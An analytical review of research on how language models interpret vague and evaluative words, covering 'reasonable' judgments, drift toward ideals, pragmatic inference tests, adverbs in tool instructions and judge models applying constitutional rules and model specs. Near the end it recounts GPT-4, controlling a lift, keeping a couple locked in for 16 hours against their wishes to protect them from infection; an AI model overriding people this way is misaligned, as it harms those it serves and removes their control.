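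The most useful finding for "reasonable" is that the models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than how much each one matters. Their numerical ratings exaggerated some effects and understated others. These errors may make no difference in an easy case. If a store ignored a spill for an hour, when other stores clean up within minutes and a mop costs nothing, every factor suggests that the store acted unreasonably. But if the precaution was expensive and about half of all stores take it, the verdict depends on the relative weight of cost and common practice, and a model that identifies both as relevant can still reach the wrong verdict.

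This also helps to explain how models could do well in Arbel's trials and still allow nine times as long as people do for detention. A model does well in this kind of trial if changing a feature moves its judgment in the same direction as people's, and it can do so even if all its judgments are too lenient by the same amount. Patel and colleagues' questions measure the level of the judgments but don't vary the features. A researcher could test both with one set of questions by asking for the reasonable number of minutes to clean up a spill, varying how crowded the store is, and comparing models' and people's answers and how much those answers change.

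Arbel proposes that judges use models as they use dictionaries, to check their own sense of what ordinary people find reasonable. He warns that models tend towards majority opinion, can amplify biases and may fall behind as social norms change. Unlike a dictionary, which lists several meanings of a word, many of the models in Patel and colleagues' study repeatedly gave the same number.

### Numbers that drift towards the ideal

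In 2024, Sivaprasad and colleagues first reported that models, like the people Bear and Knobe studied, mix the average with the ideal even when nobody has asked for a value judgment. The final version of the paper, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), extends the claim to areas such as public health and economic trends.

The basic method is to ask a model three separate questions about a quantity: the average amount, Cₐ, the ideal amount, Cᵢ, and the first number that comes to mind, Cₛ, which the researchers call the sample. They measure drift as follows:

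α = (Cₐ − Cₛ) × sign(Cₐ − Cᵢ)

α̂ = α / |Cₐ − Cᵢ|

The sign makes α positive whenever the sample lies on the ideal side of the average, whether the ideal is higher or lower. Dividing α by the distance between the average and the ideal gives α̂, which puts all quantities on one scale where 0 is the average and 1 is the ideal. For people's hours of television, α is 3.38 − 2.87 = 0.51, and α̂ is 0.51/1.75, or about 0.29, so the sample lies a little under a third of the way from the average to the ideal.

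One experiment used an invented hobby called "glubbing". GPT-4, a model from 2023, read a list of 100 people's weekly glubbing hours, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 45 and standard deviation 10. In one condition, the prompt said that glubbing was healthy and gave people with more hours better grades. In another, people with fewer hours got better grades. GPT-4 then had to give the first number of hours that came to mind, and each condition was run 100 times. Its answers averaged 46.7 when more was better and 36.5 when less was better. When asked for the average instead, GPT-4 gave figures close to the true one, so it had not misread the list.

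The first number showed no clear shift from the average when grades were left out, and no significant shift when they were assigned at random. This suggests that the model's answer depended on the link between hours and grades, not just on the mention of health. The effect was uneven, though. The upward shift was less than 2 hours and the downward shift was more than 8, which a simple mixture of average and ideal would not predict.

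The results for real quantities are much weaker evidence. In the version with published figures for each quantity, GPT-4's sample was on the ideal side of the average for 24 of the 36. The table shows some of these.

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | First number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 |
| Minutes on social media in a day | 144.1 | 30 | 3.05 |
| Percentage of students who cheat in an exam | 67.3 | 0 | 3.35 |
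| Times a person swears in a day | 80 | 0 | 2.97 |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 |

GPT-4 seems to have answered "about 3" for nearly every quantity, including daily calories. With the randomness in its output turned off, almost every first number it gave was 3, whereas people's first number for calories was 1,859. The ideal is lower than the average for most of these quantities, so any small number counts as drift towards the ideal. A program that always answered 3 would have been on the ideal side for 26 of the 36 quantities, compared with 24 for GPT-4, so GPT-4's count is almost no evidence of whether it mixes averages with ideals. The paper also gives α̂ for television as 0.92, but I get 0.07 from the figures in its table.

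According to the project's online summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the later work covered 500 concepts and 15 models, and the samples overwhelmingly leaned towards the ideal. This tendency was stronger in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. A larger set of concepts doesn't by itself remove the problem with constant answers, which depends on whether the first numbers vary sensibly with the question and how often a fixed small number would have scored as well.

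Sivaprasad and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's idea of a typical example leans towards the ideal. They gave it six short descriptions in each of eight categories, such as an uninspiring teacher who basically knows her material, and it rated how average, how ideal and how prototypical each one was. For 39 of 46 descriptions, the prototypicality rating differed from the averageness rating in the direction of the ideal rating. But in six of the eight categories, the typical rating for prototypicality was higher than for either of the others. GPT-4 also tended to rate the descriptions as more ideal than average, so a general tendency to give higher ratings for prototypicality would often look like a pull towards the ideal. In addition, one of the three questions behind the prototypicality score asked how "good" an example each description was, and a good example of a teacher can mean either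 a clear example or a teacher who is good at the job.

How much drift toward the ideal matters depends on the question. In one case study, GPT-4 acted as a doctor and recommended recovery times, which were shorter than average more often than chance would predict. Everyone would like a quick recovery, but a patient planning her return to work needs to know how long recovery takes. If someone asks what would be reasonable, however, an answer between the average and the ideal matches what Tobia found in people.

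A model that weighted the average and the ideal as people do could still give a different answer, because its ideal may differ. GPT-4 gave an ideal of exactly zero for 19 of the 36 quantities, while people did so for only one of 40. For the percentage of high-school students who drink under age, people gave an average of 35.81% and an ideal of 13.71%, so the halfway point is about 25%. GPT-4 gave 32.55% and 0%, so its halfway point is about 16%.

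A stricter ideal would make a model less tolerant of delays and data breaches. This could explain why the models in Patel and colleagues' study accepted fewer breaches than people did, but not why they accepted such long detentions. To find out how a model reaches its "reasonable" number, researchers would also need the numbers it gives for the average and the ideal. Patel and colleagues asked the models only for the reasonable amount, and did not ask people for the average, so their data can't show whether a model's answer of 90 days lies between its average and its ideal.

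## How test format and the choice of human comparison change the verdict

When a researcher tests how a language model interprets "good", the way the question is asked or the choice of people to compare the model with can reverse the result. For example, with thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more pragmatic readings of "some" when answering yes-or-no questions but fewer when answering questions with three options.

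### One set of word pairs, several kinds of question

In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (May 2026), Cho kept the word pairs the same and varied the question. The 60 pairs, such as good/excellent and warm/hot, came from Ronai and Xiang, and GPT-4o wrote 100 sentences for each pair. The models were three sizes of Flan-T5, from 2022, and three of Qwen2, from 2024. All six are old and small by the standards of late 2026, with at most 7 billion parameters.

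For the direct probability measurement, Cho gave a model "The movie is good" and compared the probabilities of two possible next sentences, "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent". For the prompted judgments, Cho used three wordings to ask what one could conclude from the remark. One was a plain question, one began by calling the model a helpful writing assistant, and one listed the possible conclusions before the question.

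Each wording came in two formats. In the single-sentence format, each prompt presented one conclusion, and Cho counted the reading as pragmatic if "Yes" was more probable for "not excellent" than for "excellent". In the two-option format, the prompt presented both conclusions and the model answered "1" or "2".

In nearly every setting, the prompts produced more pragmatic readings than the probabilities did, and the two-option format produced far more than the single-sentence one. The preferences measured by the two methods were only weakly correlated, with most correlations between about 0.10 and 0.25 and a few slightly negative. How strongly a model's probabilities favoured "not excellent" was therefore a poor predictor of how it would answer a prompt.

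The high two-option scores are hard to trust because the pragmatic conclusion was always option 1, and Cho does not report swapping the order. A model that always answered "1" would score 100%. It would also treat every word pair alike, as the Qwen2 models almost did. The table shows how steeply each model's share of pragmatic readings fell from the word pairs that most invite the inference to those that least invite it. A slope of 0 means the share was the same for every pair.

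| Method | Slopes for Flan-T5 | Slopes for Qwen2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct probabilities | −1.17 to −1.90 | −0.28 to −0.31 |
| Prompts, single sentence | −0.25 to −2.37 | −0.54 to −2.25 |
| Prompts, two options | −1.15 to −2.28 | 0 in seven of nine cases, otherwise −0.003 and −1.91 |

Cho treats steeper slopes as signs of scalar diversity, which on this measure appeared only in some combinations of model and question. But a steep slope may not mean that a model follows the human pattern. If the slopes are in percentage points per word pair, an even fall from 100% to 0% pragmatic readings over 60 pairs gives −1.7, and the steepest possible slope is −2.5, from a model that gives only pragmatic readings for the first 30 pairs and none for the rest. Flan-T5 Large reached −2.37, close to that limit.

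Cho does not specify whether the order of the word pairs came from human answers or from each model's own answers. If it came from human answers, this small model would have separated the pairs that invite the inference from the others almost perfectly. The models' own answers are the more likely source, which would also explain why none of the 42 slopes is positive. If so, a slope shows that a model distinguishes between word pairs, but not that it distinguishes them as people do.

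Even if the order of the options is balanced, the two-option format is not equivalent to the yes-or-no question that people answered in studies of scalar diversity. Suppose a listener thinks "not all" is 90% likely after "some" and "not excellent" is 60% likely after "good". If she has to choose between the two readings, she will pick the pragmatic one for both words. But if she hears that a film is good and is asked whether she would conclude that it is not excellent, she may well say no. A model that assigned the same probabilities would show scalar diversity with the yes-or-no question but not in the two-option format.

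### Whether probabilities show what a model knows

Hu and Levy give a reason to trust the probabilities a model gives to sentences over its answers to prompts. Linguists distinguish competence, what people know about their language, from performance, how they use that knowledge on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may say "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" and still know that "are" is correct. Hu and Levy suggest that the probabilities correspond to competence and the answers to performance, so a model that fails a prompted test may still have the knowledge being tested.

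The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for language models. He argues that because a model's output follows from its weights and the preceding text, more time cannot help it correct a mistake as it can help a person, and so its failures are failures of competence. But Hu and Levy point out that a model can correct some errors when the prompt includes examples or when it writes out its reasoning first. The weights are the same with or without this help, so the model's original answer did not use everything they made possible.

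Hu and Levy's argument works well for grammar because grammar has right answers. If a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" but picks "is" when someone asks, it has information that its answer did not reflect. "Good" has no right answer to check against, since a listener who takes it to mean "not excellent" isn't necessarily more correct than one who doesn't. Prompts produced more pragmatic readings than probabilities did in Cho's experiment, but neither result can show whether the models had the relevant competence.

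The probabilities in this experiment are also biased toward the literal reading, because Cho's pragmatic conclusion has the extra word "not", which usually makes a sentence less probable. Hu and Levy compared sentences with the same number of words, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Suppose that without any remark, a model gives "The movie is excellent" 20 times the probability of "The movie is not excellent", and that after "The movie is good" the ratio falls to 10. The remark has doubled the relative probability of the pragmatic conclusion, but Cho's method would still count the reading as literal. Subtracting each sentence's log probability without the remark from its log probability with it would remove this bias.

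Even then, the measurement would show what a writer is likely to say next, which may differ from what a reader infers. People who write "The movie is good" seldom add "The movie is not excellent", partly because readers can infer that. They might well go on to call the movie excellent as they become more enthusiastic.

Both of Cho's methods use probabilities from the model's output. One uses the probability of a sentence and the other uses the probability of "Yes" or "1", but they differ mainly in the text the model has just read. Neither method measures an interpretation that the model holds independently of any task.

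### When prompts do better

The newest comparison of these methods gives prompts a larger role. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested 17 open models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. The test used sentences whose truth depends on emphasis, so its questions had right answers. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and another to a friend, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, while "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false.

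Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of sentences like these and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals and bold type. Pasternak asked each two-option question in both orders and added up the log probabilities of the right answers and, separately, of the wrong ones. Any tendency to answer "A" helps the right answer in one order and hurts it equally in the other, so it cancels out. The same procedure would show how much of Qwen2's score in Cho's experiment came from a tendency to answer "1".

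All 17 models gave the right sentence the higher probability more often than chance, and in the smaller models comparing probabilities worked better than prompting. But two-option prompts did significantly better in five combinations of model and prompt, all with models of at least 12 billion parameters. The best result was 95.3%, for a prompt with the largest Gemma 4 model. Yes-or-no questions generally did worse than two-option ones.

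Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom emphasize words without being asked to, so any sentence with capitals is improbable, which obscures the difference between good and bad ones. A prompt avoids this problem because it already contains both sentences. To test the explanation, Pasternak replaced the capitals and bold type with strings of random symbols, which a model is even less likely to write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but generally more for the probabilities, and the number of combinations in which a two-option prompt did significantly better rose from 5 to 12.

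Pasternak suggests that probabilities mostly test how a model produces language and prompts test how it understands language, so researchers need both. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) notes that most tests of implied meaning cover only understanding.

### Four ways to match people

A model's answers can be "human-like" in at least four ways. They may match the answer most people give, the average human answer, the order in which people rank items, or the spread of human answers. A model can match people in some of these ways but not others.

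Suppose 100 people each name the lowest critics' score, out of 10, at which they would call a film "good". Fifteen say 5, 20 say 6, 30 say 7, 20 say 8 and 15 say 9, so the median and average are both 7. Model A answers 7 every time. Model B's answers have the same spread as people's but are each one point higher. The table compares the models with people on these answers and on five films with scores from 5 to 9.

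| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Films on which it agrees with most people | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Average lowest score (people: 7) | 7 | 8 |
| Ordering of the films, as a rank correlation with people | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Distance from people's spread of answers | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The last row uses the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two spreads to be the same:

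TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Model A matches the human median exactly and agrees with the majority about every film, but it misses all the disagreement. For example, it never calls a film with a score of 6 "good", although thirty-five people would. Model B is too strict, yet it reproduces people's disagreement better and ranks the films exactly as they do. Model A would therefore look better in a study that reported only majority agreement, but worse in one that reported only the ordering or the spread.

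The right human comparison depends on how the model will be used. An assistant that has to pick one interpretation for an unknown user may do best with the most common one. A company that uses a model to predict how customers will react to the word "affordable" needs the distribution of interpretations, because it wants to know how many customers will object.

### Where people disagree most

These verdicts can differ widely, as Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) show in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, a study of open models from 2023 and 2024. They used 798 questions such as "Is a fake watch still a watch?", which people had answered on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". People agree that a counterfeit dollar bill is not a dollar bill, but they disagree about whether a fake crowd is a crowd.

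On the most lenient measure, the researchers counted a model's answer as correct if it fell within one standard deviation of the human average. The best models passed on up to 95% of the questions. But a simple rule of answering "unsure" for adjectives such as "fake" and "definitely yes" for adjectives such as "useful" did better than every model except Llama 3 70B. When people disagree widely, the range around their average is so broad that "unsure" usually falls inside it.

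Ross and colleagues then compared the probabilities that a model gave to the five answers with the share of people who chose each one. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance that Lipkin and colleagues used for "strong", and counted a divergence of up to 0.25 as reasonably human-like. Llama 3 70B, the best model, met this standard on 75.3% of the questions.

Even this standard is easy to meet where people disagree most. For adjectives such as "fake", a program that gave all five answers equal probability had an average divergence of 0.20, better than Llama 3 70B's 0.26. The model's good overall result came from adjectives such as "useful", where most people say "definitely yes" and its divergence was only 0.08. Its fit generally worsened as people disagreed more. For example, people's ratings of whether a homemade cat is a cat were spread evenly from "definitely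 not" to "probably yes", but the model was almost certain of "definitely yes".

Some of the disagreement probably arises because people imagine different things. Ross and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 12 short stories about each phrase and then answer the question for each story. It judged that a fake crowd of hired fans was a crowd but that one made of mannequins probably was not. Using stories brought the model's answers closer to people's for "homemade cat", because some of the stories were about knitted or cardboard cats, but reduced the overall share of human-like results to 61.4%. People may also disagree about whether a film is "good" because one person compares it with others showing that week and another compares it with her favourites. Naming the comparison class would show how much disagreement remains when everyone uses the same one.

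The researchers also doubt whether one model's probabilities should match the disagreement in a population. The same problem affected the comparison of thresholds for "strong".

### Describing disagreement without reproducing it

Researchers often estimate a model's spread by asking the same question many times. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, published in July 2026, shows why this can mislead. Chaemin Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked for the probabilities instead, it was almost exactly right. That contrast alone proves little, because the model could have copied the percentages from the prompt.

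The better evidence comes from 100 questions in American opinion surveys, where the prompt did not contain the results. The researchers first had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different people, described by age, education, party and other characteristics. The total variation distance between these answers and the real survey results averaged 0.46. When they instead asked the model how the public had answered, the distance was 0.22. They also asked the same imagined person a question 50 times, and in 57% of cases the answer never changed.

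Jang and colleagues compared three instruction-trained models with versions trained only to predict text, on simple tasks such as simulating a fair coin. Instruction training raised the average distance from the requested distribution from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. Newer models vary widely. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time, while GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of its responses.

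The narrow spread of models' answers about "reasonable" amounts may therefore understate what the models have learned about human disagreement. A researcher could check by asking a model how 100 people would divide over whether a three-week building delay is reasonable. The survey questions were about opinions and experiences, so they do not show how accurate the model's answer would be for a vague word. A model that predicted people's disagreement accurately might also still apply one fixed limit whenever a user asks for something "reasonable".

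Changing the format can recover some of the spread. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the personal description, the distance from the survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing the spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

### Which people to compare with

People who share a language may interpret vague words differently. For *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people in the UK and 26 in the US to interpret remarks with "slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very" and "extremely". In one, Amy tells a friend who has given her baking tips, "You've been very helpful", and participants rated how helpful Amy found the friend. They also rated each remark without the modifier, so the researchers could measure how much the modifier added.

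British participants took "quite" to be weaker than Americans did and "very" to be stronger, each by 0.28 standard deviations. The other three words showed no reliable difference. Both groups put the five words in the same order, from "slightly" to "extremely", so a test of ordering alone would miss the disagreement. A model that matched the average of a mixed group could be slightly wrong for both British and American speakers.

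The study did not test a language model, and its samples are small. The separate results for "quite" and "very" (p = 0.023 and 0.032) would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing five words, but the overall evidence that people in the two countries interpret the modifiers differently is stronger (p = 0.006).

The evidence for a difference between the two countries is also stronger for "quite" than for "very". In a second experiment, with 39 people, a narrator rather than Amy described the tips, so the speaker had no reason to be polite. The difference disappeared for "very" but remained for "quite". This suggests that "quite" has a different literal meaning in the two countries, as dictionaries and earlier studies report.

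Machino and colleagues then fitted an extension of the polite-speech model to the answers from the first experiment. They conclude that the two groups differ both in the literal meanings they give the words and in how they expect speakers to balance informativeness against the effort of adding a word. Statistical support for the second difference is mixed. The version of the model in which everything differed between the countries scored better on one standard criterion, but the version in which only the meaning of "quite" differed scored better on another, which penalizes complexity more. Politeness contributed almost nothing to the fit.

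Researchers could follow up by giving a language model Amy's remark with "quite", describing her as British in one version and American in another, and checking whether the model's rating changes by about as much as people's ratings do.

### What a sound test would report

In a sound test of "good", researchers would ask people and models the same question. They would report who the people were, including their country and variety of English, and the model's version and thinking setting. They would try at least two formats, present the options in any two-option question in both orders, and include a control condition without the speaker's remark. If the result changed with the format, they would have to name the format in their conclusion, for instance "draws the inference when asked yes or no".

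The report would give separate rates for each word pair as well as the four comparisons with people. It would also specify whether the model's spread came from repeated answers, from probabilities, or from the model's own description of how people differ. If the researchers adjusted anything to fit the human answers, as Lipkin and colleagues did with the sharpness of the model's thresholds, the report would also include the unadjusted results.

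Researchers can expect a model to match people's judgments only as closely as people match each other. With 40 participants, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a model that differs from the sample by 10 points may be at least as close to the true rate as the sample is. Researchers can estimate this limit by randomly splitting the participants into two groups and comparing them on the same measures they use for the model.

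## What models do with vague and evaluative words in instructions

Before a model can act on a vague or evaluative word, it has to decide how the word applies. If a theatre manager asks an assistant to "slightly raise" the price of a $20 ticket, the assistant has to enter a number. If a developer's rules forbid "harmful" replies, the model has to decide whether each reply is harmful enough to withhold.

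### Ten words for "more"

*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, control over how a group of architects divided their time between three tasks. The shares had to sum to 100%, and the model could change them only by sending numbers to a software tool. The prompt was "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation", with ten different words in place of "slightly". Tabach ran each version 30 times in fresh sessions, at the temperature that makes output least random.

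| Word | Median share of time for innovation |
| --- | --- |
| moderately | 45% |
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | 60% to 70% |
| drastically, dramatically | 70% |

The four weakest words produced 50% in every run, so replacing "slightly" with "somewhat" would have made no difference. "Moderately" produced a lower percentage than "slightly", perhaps because the model interpreted it as a call for restraint. The choice of word also changed the simulated financial result by up to about $250,000.

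However, the prompt didn't include how much time the architects already spent on innovation, so a person would also have had to guess what "slightly more" meant. Tabach also didn't test the request without an adverb, so the model may choose 50% for any request for more. When the prompt specified an exact number, the model set it correctly every time, so it had no trouble using the tool.

Tabach's own ranking of the ten words by strength correlated with the model's numbers at 0.845. Tabach based the ranking on a reference grammar, but only three of the words appear in the grammar's lists.

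### When the model knows the starting point

In a second set of prompts, Tabach told the model the current share, using ten values from 0% to 89%, and asked it to "slightly increase innovation". When the share started at 0% or 5%, the stronger words now produced a share about 40 points higher than the weaker ones. The gap shrank to 5 points at a starting share of 50% and disappeared at 75%, where all ten words produced 80%.

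In Tabach, the starting point explained 78% of the variation in the model's ranked answers, and the word explained 8%. Tabach concludes that the starting point matters far more than the word, but this comparison is misleading because the main measure is the final share, not the change. Suppose a model always added 5 percentage points for "slightly" and 15 for "drastically". Both words would have stable meanings, but the starting point would still explain most of the variation, because the model would end at 15% or 25% from a start of 10%, and at 55% or 65% from a start of 50%.

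The result at 75% is better evidence that the model stopped distinguishing between the words. It could have added up to 25 points, but it added only five for "drastically", the same as for "slightly".

The model may have added those five points by moving 20% of the other two tasks' time to innovation, since five is a fifth of the remaining 25. From 89%, "drastically" usually raised the share to 91.2%, which is a fifth of the remaining 11 points. Tabach also gives examples of rises of 16.4, 13.6 and 9.4 points from 18%, 32% and 53%, and each is exactly a fifth of what remained. Tabach suggests instead that the model imitates irregular starting numbers, but a 20% cut to the other tasks would produce the same irregular figures. Such a cut can't explain every result, because strong words added much more than a fifth of the remainder when innovation's share started very low.

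At 89%, the model made small increases for "slightly" and the other words up to "moderately", but for "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" it replied in text without changing anything in all 30 runs for each word. It usually explained that the shares had to sum to 100%. Declining can be a sensible response to a request for a large increase when little room is left. However, the model declined 29 times out of 30 for "dramatically" and only twice for "drastically", a difference that is harder to defend.

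Raising the temperature to 0.7 made the model's answers vary more, but the median answers for the ten words still took only six different values when the prompt gave no starting share.

The study covers one model, one invented task and only requests for increases. It has no human baseline, though Tabach plans to collect one. People might well treat "slightly" and "marginally" as the same instruction, so the model may not be wrong to do so. People would probably be less willing to accept that "slightly" and "drastically" mean the same thing when the starting value is 75%.

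### Measuring disagreement over a written rule

The written rules that developers use to train models contain words such as "harmful", "cruelty" and "respect". These words have no numeric scale, as a share of working time does, so researchers usually compare yes-or-no verdicts on whether a reply complies with the rules.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studies rules of the kind used in Constitutional AI. In this training method, a model criticizes and revises replies using written principles, and a model then judges which of two replies follows a principle better. These judgments become the training signal, so one model's interpretation of "harmful" can shape how another model behaves.

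The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. They asked five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. To measure disagreement about a reply, they used entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) · log₂ P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of judges who gave verdict y. If all five agree, D is 0. A four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. One dissenting judge therefore raises D nearly three quarters as much as a three-to-two split does, so a high average D may come from a single model that is much stricter than the rest.

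For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others on more than half of the replies. The judges disagreed most often, on 94% of the replies, about a rule that a reply "must clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They disagreed on only 24% of the replies about a rule that a reply must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery, cruelty and degrading treatment.

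"Cruelty" is no more precise than "equality", so the evaluative words probably don't explain this difference. Most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with equality, but the judges had to answer yes or no and couldn't say that a rule didn't apply. A soup recipe doesn't clearly recognize anyone's rights, so a strict judge would say that it breaks the rule, while another would say that it doesn't because the rule wasn't meant for recipes.

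The rewording by He and colleagues may have added to the problem. Under Anthropic's original principles, a judge picks which of two replies does something "most", which requires only ranking them. The reworded versions state what a reply "must" do, which also requires a threshold. Two judges who agree that one reply supports equality more than another can still disagree about whether either supports it enough.

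### Borrowing canons from the law

Courts have long used rules of thumb, called canons, to interpret statutes. He et al. turned twelve of these canons into instructions for the judges. The "narrow" instruction was to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at a purpose, and the "broad" one was to serve the purpose even if that meant departing from the text. The "negative implication" instruction was to treat anything missing from a list as deliberately left out.

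The researchers tested the canons on the five rules with the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. The table shows the average entropy, with the rules shortened.

| Rule | No canon | Narrow | Broad | Most effective canon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Minimize unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (broad; harmonization) |
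| Demonstrate caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (harmonization) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 (negative implication) |

("Harmonization" means reading the parts of a rule so that they don't conflict, and "surplus meaning" means assuming that every word adds something.)

The best canon for each rule reduced disagreement by a quarter to a third, but no single canon worked well for all five rules. The broad reading, for example, was among the best for the rule on assumptions about users but slightly increased disagreement about the rule on human control. A developer would therefore have to test the canons on each rule before choosing one.

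Narrowing the set of permitted interpretations can increase entropy, although He and colleagues argue that it can only reduce entropy or leave it unchanged. If ten of twelve interpreters say yes, the entropy is 0.65. If a canon then rules out eight of those ten, the remaining four split evenly and the entropy rises to 1. An instruction reduces disagreement only if it excludes a larger share of the minority interpretations than of the majority ones.

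For replies where the broad and narrow readings led to opposite verdicts, judges without a canon usually gave verdicts closer to the broad reading. Exceptions included a rule to be ethical and avoid "toxicity, racism, sexism, and other forms of harm", which most of the judges interpreted narrowly.

### Rewriting the rules

He and colleagues also trained a small model to rewrite rules so that different interpretations would lead to the same verdict. It earned a higher reward for reducing disagreement and for staying close to the original text:

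reward = 0.8 · (1 − average disagreement) + 0.2 · similarity to the original

In this part of the study, the "interpreters" were a single Qwen model following each of the twelve canons in turn. The table gives the average disagreement on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

| Original wording | Revised wording | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
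| "respect" everyone's privacy, reputation and property | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "respect" freedom of thought and religion | not contain content that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

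The reductions are large, between 72% and 95%. But the first revision removed nine tenths of the disagreement while keeping the word "cruelty", so the improvement didn't come from making that word clearer. It may have come from cases like the soup recipe, which arguably breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose cruelty. It plainly doesn't promote cruelty either, so everyone can agree that it follows the new rule. In a conversation that is about cruelty, such as a request for a harsh punishment for a child, the judges would still have to decide what the word covers.

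Low entropy also doesn't show which verdict the interpreters agree on. In an earlier attempt, the researchers prompted a model to revise the rules but did not train it. The rule about long-term risks became a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Interpreters would easily agree that most replies break this rule. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions thought this one had changed the rule's meaning. Most accepted the five revisions in the table, although the new rule on cruelty no longer requires a model to speak out against it.

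There is another reason to doubt that these revisions would make different models agree. The rule about equality divided the five judge models more than any other, but it was the most stable of all 56 rules when Qwen applied different canons to it. The five models mostly agreed about the rules on cruelty and freedom of thought, but the researchers chose those rules for rewriting because the canons changed Qwen's verdicts. One model following twelve instructions is therefore a poor substitute for twelve readers, and the revised rules still need to be tested with different models and with people.

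### Two readings of "minimize harm"

He and colleagues give the example of "minimize harm", a rule that a model could read narrowly, as covering only physical harm, or broadly, as including harm to feelings and reputation. Suppose a writer asks for an honest opinion of her novel, and the model replies that the plot is dull and no publisher will want it. The reply follows the rule on the narrow reading, since it puts nobody in physical danger, but breaks it on the broad reading, since a gentler reply would have hurt her less.

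The canons don't settle the matter. The ordinary meaning of "harm" covers both kinds, and the rule's purpose depends on what its writers were worried about. They may have wanted only to stop models from helping with violence, or also to make them considerate.

The broad reading still leaves open how much hurt counts as harm. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "harmful" as an example of a word that is both ambiguous and vague. The word is also evaluative, so knowing how much the honest opinion will upset the writer doesn't settle whether it harms her, since it may save her years of sending out a weak manuscript.

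A model can notice both readings and still act badly. In a dialogue that He and colleagues published, GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic. GPT-4 acknowledged that locking them in could count as harm, but it kept the doors shut to protect them from infection. It kept the doors shut even after being told that 16 hours had passed and one of the couple was crying. This is a single conversation with an old model, but in it GPT-4 had to weigh one harm against another, and a definition of "harm" would not have told it how to do so.

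### Disagreement over published specifications

Developers also publish longer documents that describe how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently models apply OpenAI's Model Spec. They generated requests that force a choice between two values, collected replies from OpenAI models, and asked Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each reply complied with the spec.

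The judges read the whole specification. Over 5,000 replies, Claude flagged 48.1% as violations or unclear cases, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the replies. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, and Fleiss' kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judges flagged about 40% of replies on average. Two judges who each flagged 40% at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. The observed average was 72%, so the judges achieved 20 of the possible 48 percentage points of agreement above chance. This ratio, about 0.42, is the kappa that Zhang and colleagues report.

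In one case, a parent with religious objections asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. The judge o3 accepted the reply because it contained no false statements. Claude rejected it as inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. Both interpretations of "factual" are defensible. The requests were meant to be difficult, so these figures probably overstate how often the judges would disagree in everyday use.

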